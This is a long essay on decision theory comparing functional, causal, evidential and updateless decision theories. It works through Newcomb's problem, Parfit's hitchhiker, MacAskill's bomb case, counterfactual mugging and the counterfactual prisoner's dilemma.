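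Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, goes further. A follower of FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7,336 because they are computing the same sum, so if you imagine the answer being different, you have to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators also happen to be pink, imagining one of them green gives you no reason to change the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the displays *subjunctive dependence*, and they think the same link holds between you and an accurate predictor, because she has worked out what your decision procedure will output.

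The three theories can now be written as rules for choosing an action a after observing x. Each tells you to pick the action that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the conditions after the bar. The "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting a variable to a chosen value and working out what changes as a result, while leaving everything else alone. FDT(x) is the output of the decision procedure when the agent has observed x. A full statement of FDT would also list the agent's probabilities and her diagram of what depends on what.

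FDT differs from CDT in two ways. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her procedure, and the predictor's forecast with it, whereas a CDT agent imagines changing only her own act. The FDT agent also doesn't condition on her observation x. She uses it to identify which output she is choosing, but not to rule out the worlds in which she would have observed something else.

Suppose she sees two full boxes. If her procedure outputs "take one" when both are full, then with probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 he made a mistake, so she would find the second box empty and take the $1,000. The expected value is $990,010. If her procedure outputs "take both", she would find the second box empty and get $1,000 with probability 0.99, and get $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, for an expected value of $11,000. She therefore takes one box, even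 though she can already see the million. By the same reasoning, she pays the driver.

Policy evaluation gives these figures. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses whole policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter for their examples. That version is close to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

FDT is distinct from EDT, as a well-known medical example shows. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a follower of CDT would treat this case differently from Newcomb's problem if she could bind herself in advance. She would gladly bind herself to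 take one box before the predictor made his forecast, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

They also argue that if it is rational to commit to something in advance, it should be rational to behave predictably as if you had committed. Barnett's gym example showed that a similar principle fails in general. But unlike the gym-goer, the traveller has no earlier step she could have missed.

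### The ability to bind yourself

A causal decision theorist can blame the traveller's death on her circumstances. If she could have signed a binding contract in the desert, signing it would have been the right choice under CDT, and she would have survived.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend standard decision theory in this way against puzzles that involve infinitely many choices. In a monetary version of one puzzle, someone offers you $500, then $250 thirty seconds later, then $125 fifteen seconds after that, and so on, making infinitely many offers within a minute. If you accept infinitely many, you lose $10,000. Accepting any single offer can't change whether you accept infinitely many of the others, so each time you are better off taking the money. You therefore accept them all, gain $1,000 and lose $10,000. If you could irrevocably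 bind yourself, you would commit to taking only the first ten offers and gain about $999. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the ability to bind yourself can be extremely useful, but that a rational agent may lack it.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this defence into the general principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. "Binding", he says, could mean having an extra option, such as signing a contract, that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan, or it could mean having the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Only the first helps here, because an agent strong-willed enough to carry out a plan her theory forbids is no longer following the theory.

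Meacham shows that the principle would also affect other disputes. For example, it would weaken the argument that EDT must be better than CDT because EDT's followers get rich in Newcomb's problem, since a follower of CDT would also get rich if she could bind herself early enough. But he rejects the principle. He compares it with an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to "mixed acts", in which an agent leaves her choice to a random device, and thinks both excuses fail for similar reasons.

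The principle needs limits. Meacham credits Elga with the example of a rule that tells you to maximise expected utility if you can bind yourself and to minimise it if you can't. The rule gives terrible advice only to people who can't bind themselves, so the principle would excuse it. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to rules that depend only on an agent's probabilities, utilities and available acts. Even then, the principle seems to me too lenient, because a theory of choice is supposed to advise people about the options they have, and the traveller doesn't have the option of signing a contract.

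Meacham's alternative is a *cohesive* decision theory, which makes binding unnecessary. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent could face, where the problem includes the agent's current beliefs. On the cohesive theory, an agent should follow the comprehensive strategy with the highest expected utility under her initial probabilities, which amounts to policy evaluation. The traveller pays because the best strategy includes paying, and she doesn't choose a new strategy when she reaches town. Unlike FDT, the theory doesn't need a special kind of dependence between calculations.

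Barnett defends a causal theory of the same kind. He accepts that it is counterintuitive for an agent not to condition on what she has observed, but argues that this becomes a virtue when she has to give assurances that others can rely on, as the traveller does.

### The bomb

A policy that is best on average can still turn out very badly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and give the example of a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage. He blackmails only people he expects to pay, but 0.09% of the time he wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing therefore costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. A follower of FDT refuses even after the blackmail letter has arrived and $1,000,000 is at stake. She would pay if the blackmailer made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time.

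The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), describes a case where the loss is much harder to accept. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. If the simulation took the right box, she put a bomb in the left one; otherwise she put nothing in it. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice or ever predict you again.

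Suppose the simulation also saw a bomb, so that the prediction depends on what you would do in this very situation. Let L be the value of your life in dollars.

- If your policy is to take the left box even when you see a bomb in it, the predictor almost always leaves the box empty and you pay nothing. You die only if she makes a mistake, so the expected cost is 10^−24 × L.
- If your policy is to take the right box when you see a bomb, she almost always puts one there, and the expected cost is almost exactly $100.

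The left-box policy is better ex ante as long as 10^−24 × L is less than $100, so L must be less than $10^26, roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. People accept far greater risks than one in a trillion trillion to save much less than $100, for instance when they cross a road to get to a cheaper shop, even if no sum of money could make up for their death. If a trillion trillion people had the left-box policy, about one would burn and the rest would each save $100.

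But you can see the bomb, so you know you will burn if you take the left box. FDT still recommends taking it, while CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: when you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. Some would object that nobody should ever be completely certain of anything. He replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

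Schwarz objects to FDT with a less deadly case. Someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, and you can stop him by paying $1 once. If he almost never misjudges people, FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that a defender of FDT would accept.

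Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the traveller should also keep her $1,000, because she is certain that she is in town. So you can't use the principle to justify avoiding the bomb and still hold that a purely selfish traveller should pay. Gauthier's later test supports both paying the driver and avoiding the bomb. Paying leaves you better off than if you had never planned to pay, whereas taking the left box leaves you dead when you could have lost only $100. The predictor will foresee that someone who uses this test would take the right box, and so will put a bomb in the left one. She will almost certainly lose $100, which seems a reasonable price. However, she can no longer say that she always follows the policy that is best ex ante.

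### The replies

Abram Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's critique, told him that FDT is meant to do well by expected utility under the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill answers with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that the prior would absurdly favour avocado. The objection fails because, as a commenter under the critique explains, a policy can respond to what you learn. "Choose whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility under the prior than "choose avocado". The walker's policy responded to the weather forecast in the same way.

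The same commenter argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how people come to be in it. MacAskill's story mentions a predictor and an error rate, and these imply a range of possible outcomes, almost all of which go well for someone with the left-box policy. We should therefore judge the policy by all of them. This argument explains where the prior comes from, but doesn't give you a reason to keep using it after you have seen the bomb.

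Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would naturally have taken that box, and the real one would be empty unless the predictor made a mistake. What you would do on seeing a bomb would then have no effect on her prediction, so paying the $100 would also be the best choice under policy evaluation. The objection therefore works only if the simulation saw a bomb, as in the calculation above.

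In the debate over *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), which tries to refute MacAskill's critique, defenders also stressed that someone who takes the left box will almost never find a bomb in it. A commenter on Schwarz's post went further, arguing that his cases against FDT are impossible if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz replied that he meant all his predictors to be fallible. With a fallible predictor, an agent with the left-box policy can find the bomb, and the low probability of this doesn't settle what she should do when it happens.

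*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by going back to what these problems assume. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display both depend on addition. Likewise, the post argues that if the prediction and the agent's choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the right answer to Newcomb's problem. By the same reasoning, a procedure that outputs "left" in the bomb case would almost certainly have led the predictor to leave the left box empty. MacAskill can accept this, but he denies that it matters to someone who can see the bomb in the box.

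He also doubts that the assumption usually holds. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She has not worked through your reasoning, so FDT seems to treat her forecast like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes, although the case for taking one seems just as good. He also argues that there isn't always a fact about whether two systems are running the same calculation. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it gives the same answers as ours depends on what people there mean by the sign. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) combines the two kinds of complaint, calling the theory too vague to give real recommendations and the recommendations it supposedly gives extremely implausible. The complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to Meacham's theory in the same way, because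 his theory doesn't depend on which calculations are the same, but the bomb is a problem for both theories.

### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how you compare them with followers of CDT. The follower of CDT does better if you compare two people who are both facing a blackmailer or both seeing two full boxes, but the follower of FDT often does better if you also count how often each gets into those situations. Schwarz prefers to compare how people do across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they got into them, but admits he can't show that this measure is the right one.

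He also offers a case in which FDT seems to do badly on either measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So if he follows FDT, he has children and a worse life than a follower of CDT would have. This case is less clear than the bomb because it depends on the father having used the same theory in the same situation, and we then have to ask why the father had children when it would make him miserable too.

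MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have confused the best procedure for making decisions with the standard that makes a decision right, which may differ. In chess, a beginner does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early, but winning still means checkmating the opponent. He suggests using CDT to judge everything separately, including acts, characters and rules. This extends to the traveller the split verdict that some causal decision theorists give on Newcomb's problem. It may be right to be someone who pays drivers but wrong to pay once you are in town, so the traveller at the cash machine still has no reason to pay.

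*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) instead tries to give her one. It proposes treating these choices as cooperation with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory, and claims that this leads to the same recommendations in practice while being much less counterintuitive. This may well describe how people think about the driver, since your earlier self gave an assurance and you are alive because of it. But if paying is a matter of loyalty to your past self, you can weigh that loyalty against other things you care about, and it could be worth $1,000 to you but not your life.

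## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a prize in a world that did not happen

Someone who pays the stranger after the coin has landed tails gets nothing in return, unlike someone who pays the driver $1,000 for a rescue. The stranger's offer comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the stranger is a being called Omega.

As before, Omega asks you for $100 because a fair coin landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. You know that Omega never lies and that it can work out what you would have done in a situation that never arose. You also know that your decision now will affect nothing else. You will never meet Omega again, and you first heard of the offer after the toss.

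### Before the toss and after it

A policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss and −$100 once you know the coin landed tails. Refusing is worth $0 at either point.

Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability q, a payer expects 5,000q − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 5,000(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

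Nesov notes that if you had known about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused to pay Omega. If the coin landed tails, you would then pay Omega because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. But you had no chance to sign one, so whether you pay depends only on how you make decisions.

The idea is slightly older than the post. One of Nesov's commenters points to a puzzle by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. You meet either a beggar or a god each day on a road in ancient Greece. You can give the beggar a penny. The god gives you a gold coin only if you would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff gave the penny, because his rule was to make the plan that is best by your present expectations and stick to it. Since the meetings happen daily, generous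 travellers visibly grow rich. Omega's offer comes only once, so a person who pays on tails has no winnings from other days to offset the loss.

### Why both standard theories refuse

Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, because they take the coin's result into account before they compare acts. This assumes that the agent is sure she is not a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction.

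Comparing policies instead of acts isn't enough to favor paying. Suppose an agent evaluates the policy of paying using the probabilities she has after seeing tails. The policy would have earned her $10,000 on heads, but heads now has probability zero, so the policy is still worth −$100. To favor paying, she also has to leave the coin's result out of the calculation. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about the two transparent boxes: a CDT follower who didn't condition on what she sees would leave the $1,000, just as an FDT follower does.

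Both theories recommend binding yourself to pay if you get the chance early enough. A follower of EDT would bind herself at any time before she learns the result of the coin toss, because doing so is evidence that Omega predicts she will pay. A follower of CDT would do so only before Omega has examined her. After that, binding herself can no longer affect the prediction and only gives her a 50% chance of losing $100.

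### Who gets the benefit

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* sorts the cases where policy evaluation does better by who benefits. In an *all-upside* case, following the best policy makes you better off in the situation where you are choosing. In a *mixed-upside* case, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to another possible version of you that you no longer believe exists by the time you choose.

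The hitchhiker's case is all-upside, if we ignore the driver's rare mistakes. A traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches the cash machine, so nobody in town is richer for being a refuser. Refusers do meet Omega, and when the coin lands tails they leave with $100 more than payers do. As a commenter under Demski's post puts it, the self who faces Omega exists whatever she chooses, whereas in an all-upside case she would never have been in that situation if she chose differently.

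You can therefore pay the driver and refuse Omega without contradicting yourself. Gauthier's later test, which compares carrying out a plan with never having made it, gives the same answers, because on tails a plan to pay Omega leaves you $100 worse off than no plan. Demski agrees that a theory can recommend the best policy in all-upside cases but not in others. He thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would recommend paying Omega but not the driver.

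### Dai's updateless decision theory

Later in 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It treats the agent as a program, S, that has access to its own code. The program's input, X, is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and its output, Y, is the decision. The world is also a program, which runs S as one of its parts. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, it starts with a list of candidates and a utility for each way they might run. The agent then chooses as follows.

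1. On receiving input X, it considers each possible output Y.
2. For each Y, it works out how the candidate programs would run if S returned Y on input X. This includes any part of them that predicts S or always gives the same answers as S.
3. Where it can't be certain, it assigns probabilities to the different ways the programs might run.
4. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

The agent never updates, but it can ignore a candidate program that neither gives S the input X nor depends on S's answer to X in any other way, because the program runs the same whatever S returns. In everyday problems this has the same effect as updating. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white, without putting them back, while the agent forecasts each colour. The rule with the best average score gives red a probability equal to the share of red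 balls left in the urn, as someone who updated after every draw would.

When Omega asks for $100, the agent still has to consider what happens on heads. If the coin lands heads, S never receives the input "tails", but Omega calculates what S would return on that input and decides whether to pay based on the answer. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay", the agent ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it keeps its $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. With these sums, "pay" has the higher average even if Omega's prediction is uncertain, as long as returning "pay" raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

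McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for this theory and for a later version that Dai called UDT1.1. Write E for a way in which all the candidate programs might run. The original version picks the output Y that maximises

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the program returns Y on input X. UDT1.1 picks a whole function f from inputs to outputs, maximising

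Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). The two can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you see a coin land and may ask for $10 or $20, but you get nothing unless you would have asked for the same amount had it landed the other way. An agent that chooses one output at a time, and for some reason expects its other self to ask for $10, will also ask for $10. An agent that chooses a whole function will ask for $20 in both cases. Omega asks for money in only one situation, so here the versions agree.

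### A simplified model

For a problem this small, we can leave out the programs and keep five ingredients:

- the possible worlds, heads and tails, each with probability ½
- the situations in which the agent has to decide, of which there is one: Omega asks for $100 after tails
- the actions available there, paying and refusing
- the policies, of which there are two: paying when asked and refusing when asked
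- an outcome for each combination of a world and a policy, with a utility for each outcome

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, V(π), as in the umbrella case.

| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The model makes paying look like the obvious choice because it leaves out which situations the agent experiences in each world. The table doesn't show that Omega asks for money only when the coin lands tails, or that the person choosing knows it did. Someone who refuses to pay thinks that knowing the coin landed tails settles the matter, so the table can't persuade her.

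The model also shows how much money the best policy can cost you. Suppose the coin had a one in a thousand chance of landing tails, and it landed tails. Omega now offers you $10,000 as a gift. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 only if it had predicted that you would refuse the gift on tails. Before the toss, a policy of refusing has an expected value of $9,990 and a policy of accepting has an expected value of $10, so the best policy is to refuse the $10,000 even though you could simply take it.

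### Barnett's policy-based causal theory

Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* evaluates policies using ordinary causes and effects. He draws a causal diagram in which the agent's policy influences both her act and any prediction of it. For a decision problem D and an act a, let π(D, a) be the policy of being the kind of agent who does a in D. The agent chooses the act that maximises

Σ_o Cr(o | do(Policy = π(D, a))) · U(o)

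where o now stands for an outcome and Cr for the agent's degree of belief.

Barnett prefers this to FDT because a follower of FDT has to suppose something contradictory. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function with a fixed output, and she has to suppose that it gives a different one. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. She can suppose without contradiction that she had been a different kind of agent.

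You might object that you can't choose what kind of agent you have been. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of problems, each paired with an act. If you are free to choose the act in a problem, you are free to choose between policies that pair that problem with different acts.

With this formula, an agent pays Omega only if Cr still assigns heads some probability. If Cr already includes the coin's result, paying is worth −$100, as before. Barnett therefore has to say that the agent should leave some of her observations out of the calculation, since he thinks we can't otherwise take proper account of predictors. His theory needs a rule for which observations to leave out.

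### What you would have committed to

Almost everyone accepts that you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the toss. Many of Nesov's commenters conclude that you should pay even if you never had that chance. One of them suggests doing whatever your past self would have committed to, given your present preferences and perfect knowledge. But he then notices that perfect knowledge includes the fact that the coin will land tails, and a past self who knew that would not have committed to paying.

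The rule works only if we imagine a past self who knows about the offer but not the result. You were never in that position, since you knew about neither before the toss and know about both now. Another commenter thinks the natural choice is to judge by the information he actually has. The commitment argument doesn't show that he is wrong, because its premise is that he should judge by different information.

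Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, says that committing yourself in the relevant sense would mean turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without deciding anything. You may have had an excellent reason to become an automaton yesterday, but it doesn't follow that you should behave like one today if you are still free to choose.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This general commitment would cover offers you haven't thought of, including Omega's, and anyone who reads about the problem in time can make it. But the person in the story hasn't made it. The post also presents commitment as a way of forcing your future self to act irrationally, so even having made it would not make paying rational when Omega asks.

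One of Nesov's commenters offers a more everyday example. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000. Its van reaches your house with only two tickets left while you are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Two people reply that they would pay him, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others answer that Bob is a friend whose favours you want to encourage, and that he might well have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't repay him. Bob has also spent $100 on your behalf, whereas Omega has spent nothing, so you can feel that you owe Bob the money without thinking you owe Omega anything.

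### Whether an agent would stay a refuser

A commenter who works on AI defends paying on different grounds. He argues that an agent that refuses Omega but can rewrite its own decision procedure will rewrite itself to pay in situations like this one. He sees little point in studying theories that an agent would abandon as soon as it thought about them. A commenter under Demski's post agrees and adds that ordinary expected utility is enough to justify the change. An agent offered the chance today to become a payer in tomorrow's mugging gains $4,950 in expectation by accepting.

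The argument shows that a refuser who expects such offers would rewrite itself, but not that it would adopt UDT. Rewriting itself to pay is worth $4,950 before the toss and −$100 after the coin lands tails. A follower of CDT would therefore rewrite itself to pay only when its new procedure can still influence the prediction, and to refuse in all other cases.

Barnett works through Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailer example with smaller sums. The virus would cost the agent $150, and the blackmailer demands $100 to stop it. He already has a copy of the agent's original code, so an agent that follows CDT thinks it can no longer affect whether he releases the virus. If p is the probability that he does, the expected cost is $150p if the agent rewrites itself to refuse and $100p if it leaves its code unchanged. It therefore leaves its code unchanged and will pay if he releases the virus.

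A procedure is awkward if it treats predictions differently depending on when the predictor examined the agent. But an agent that has adopted such a procedure for these reasons has no reason to change again, so stability alone doesn't rule it out. The argument also gives a person who has just seen tails no reason to pay, since nobody in her position would choose to become a payer for a coin she has already seen.

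### The sort of person who pays

Another defence of paying starts with the case where the coin lands heads. Omega tells you that you missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks.

But someone whose coin has landed tails can just as sensibly wish that she were someone who refuses. Such wishes can also support bad policies, as one of Nesov's commenters shows by swapping the two sums. Suppose the coin lands heads, and Omega tells you that it would have given you $100 if you had been willing to hand over $10,000 on tails. You have missed out on $100, so you may well wish that you had been willing, but that policy loses $4,950 on average.

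The reply under the post is that the answer depends on how likely each side of the offer is. This is correct, but it means that the average payoff before the toss determines which sort of person you should want to be. The person who refuses on tails already accepts that paying has the better average, but she doubts that she should still go by it now that she knows the result.

### No-mega

The next objection is to the calculation, and someone who accepts policy evaluation can still raise it. A commenter called Caspian describes No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega. No-mega predicts what you would have done if you had met Omega instead and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid, without asking you to do anything.

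Suppose you are sure to meet one of them, No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. The policies are then worth:

- Pay Omega on tails: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuse: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter gets 9/29, about 0.31, because he sets the loss on tails at $1,000 instead of $100. If you thought the two equally likely, paying would be worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so even someone who judges by policy should refuse.

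One reply is that once Omega has appeared, you know that Omega exists and have no evidence of No-mega. This would be a good answer in ordinary life, but it relies on updating. Someone who doesn't update on the coin's result needs a reason to update on Omega's appearance. If she judges by the prior, worlds in which she meets No-mega still count, and what she gets there depends on what she would do if Omega asked.

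A better reply is that we can invent other beings just as easily. Suppose one gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega and nothing to people who wouldn't. If it is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, and Omega's own offer makes paying the better policy again. A policy can also depend on what you know. Another commenter notes that it matters whether No-mega predicts what you would do if you knew about it or if you didn't. If it predicts only what you would do without knowing, refusing Omega because you have heard of No-mega won't earn you anything.

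The cancellation works only if you have no more reason to expect one such being than the other. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers powerful lizards that reward people for rejecting counterfactual muggings. The lizards might do this on many worlds, so the hypothesis doesn't have to single out Earth. But if there is a limit to how much utility anyone can have, spreading the rewards over many worlds means that less depends on what people do here. The commenter suggests that the lizards could get round this by rewarding only those who reject every mugging on every world. It is hard to say how probable any of this is, but a follower of UDT has to give it some probability before she knows whether to pay.

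### Which prior

Demski says that the claim that paying has a higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior", but in some ways the answer is not very sensitive to it. You probably thought it extremely unlikely that you would ever meet Omega, but this doesn't affect which policy is better, because it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss by the same factor. If the chance of meeting Omega was one in a billion, the policy of paying was worth a billionth of $4,950, which is still positive. Only the relative probabilities of heads, tails and any rival predictors matter. Without rivals, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is more than about 1%.

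A fair coin isn't enough to make paying a good policy. Omega may know how the coin will land before it decides to approach you. Nesov thinks this doesn't matter if you had no idea about the result, but another commenter adds that Omega's decision to make the offer must not depend on that knowledge. If Omega approaches people only when the coin is going to land tails, nobody ever receives $10,000, and a policy of paying loses $100 every time.

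You and Omega may also have different priors. In the comments under his post, Demski discusses an Omega that asks for $10 now because it would have given you $1,000,000 in a world that you always considered incredibly unlikely. If your prior gave that world less than about one chance in 100,000, you would expect the policy of paying to lose money on average, however likely Omega thought that world was. He argues that you should use your own prior, because only then would you already have the policy you would want to change to. He also wonders whether his answer would change if Omega consulted a copy of you that had been altered to share Omega's prior.

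But your prior has changed many times during your life, and whether you should pay can depend on which one you use. Suppose that after the toss, but before Omega speaks to you, a friend who has glimpsed the coin tells you that it landed tails. She is right 99.5% of the time. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you only if it predicted that you would pay after hearing this from her. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by your probabilities before she spoke. By your probabilities after she spoke but before Omega did, it is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100, which is −$49.50. Someone who says "use the prior" must therefore also say whether that prior includes your friend's report.

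Meacham's answer is to use the probabilities you ought to have with no evidence at all. Barnett notes that philosophers disagree about whether these are the same for everyone. If they are not, two rational people with the same evidence could give Omega different answers. He also objects that, even if we could specify these probabilities non-arbitrarily, using them discards information relevant to the decision. He proposes that the agent use her current beliefs to ask what would follow if her policy had been different. This works well for the gym membership, but for Omega's coin it again raises the problem of which observations to leave out.

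For a program, a more natural starting point is the prior its creator held when writing it. In a comment under his post, Dai suggests that a program should do what its creator would have wanted for each input it might receive. When the creator wrote the program, the coin was still as likely to land heads as tails, so the program pays. A person has no such creator whose prior she could use.

If you follow UDT, you have to keep using whichever prior you chose at the start. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes what happens if Omega returns a week after you paid and asks for another $100 based on the same toss. Your prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so by that prior, paying again is as good a deal as it was the first time. If Omega comes back every week for a year, and each request has its own $10,000 prize on heads, you will pay $5,200 over a single toss that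 you knew from the start had landed tails.

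## The symmetric offer: when those who pay end up richer either way

Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails can point out that she is $100 richer than someone who paid after the same result. In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on the forum LessWrong why anyone should pay. Within a few days, he and a commenter called Cousin_it had independently found a version of the offer in which the payer ends up richer however the coin lands.

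In *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong describes a symmetric offer. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100, whether the coin landed heads or tails. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
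| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The symmetric offer combines two copies of the original mugging, one for each result of the toss. Paying on heads costs you $100 on heads and earns you $10,000 on tails, and paying on tails does the reverse. Before the toss, each has an expected value of $4,950.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Here the two players are you if the coin lands heads and you if it lands tails. Whichever way it lands, refusing to pay leaves you $100 better off, regardless of what you would have done had it landed the other way. But if you would refuse in both cases, you get nothing, whereas if you would pay in both, you get $9,900.

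You would get $10,000 if you refused on heads but would have paid on tails. For that, you need a reason to pay on tails that doesn't apply on heads. Someone who refuses because she already knows how the coin landed would have the same reason to refuse if it had landed the other way.

Leong concludes that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts. An agent who ignores every world that didn't happen refuses in either world, and so ends up with nothing in the one that did happen, the only world she cares about. The usual case for policy evaluation compares averages over the prior, a standard that a refuser can reject, but here the payer is ahead in each world separately.

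A follower of CDT can give the same answer as in Newcomb's problem: Omega has already made its prediction, so refusing gets her $100 more than paying would. If she accepts walking away from Newcomb's problem with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, this case gives her little new reason to reconsider. It is a stronger challenge to someone who takes one box and pays the driver in Parfit's case, but refuses Omega because the coin didn't land heads.

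### The sealed envelope

In 2026, Leong published a version with higher stakes, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. After the coin toss, Omega writes down what you would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and seals the paper in an envelope. It then explains everything, including the result of the toss, and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope, and if it had written that you would refuse, it does $1 million of damage to you. People who would pay whichever way the coin landed lose $1, and people who would refuse either way lose $1 million.

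One commenter said he would refuse. He argued that his other self doesn't exist and so can't be harmed, and that he was safe too, because that other self never existed to refuse anything. Someone replied that Omega would correctly predict his refusal in the other world, since he had just announced it, and would punish him. The reply is right because the contents of the real envelope depend on what he would have done in the other world, even if that world is imaginary.

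Another comment raised the difference between a bribe and a threat. Someone who refuses all threats, to avoid encouraging more of them, might refuse to pay the $1. Leong responded by adding two conditions to the scenario: nobody will ever find out, and refusing can't deter Omega. The earlier version, with its prize of $10,000, doesn't need these conditions.

Leong uses the new version to challenge the principle that an agent should stop caring about possible worlds once her observations rule them out. This is close to separability, Hammond's assumption that an agent should judge only what remains of a decision tree. But the envelope is part of what remains, so an agent can accept separability, update on the coin and still want the paper inside to say that she would have paid. She makes a mistake only if she also thinks that her choice now has no bearing on what the paper says.

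### Whether a correlation is enough

A commenter on Leong's original post made this into an objection. You probably make decisions the same way on heads and tails, so if you pay now, Omega has probably predicted that you would have paid on the other side. You can therefore pay for the same reason you take one box in Newcomb's problem, to get money for yourself in the actual world. In the one-sided case, paying benefits only a self who doesn't exist, so you can refuse there and still pay in the symmetric case.

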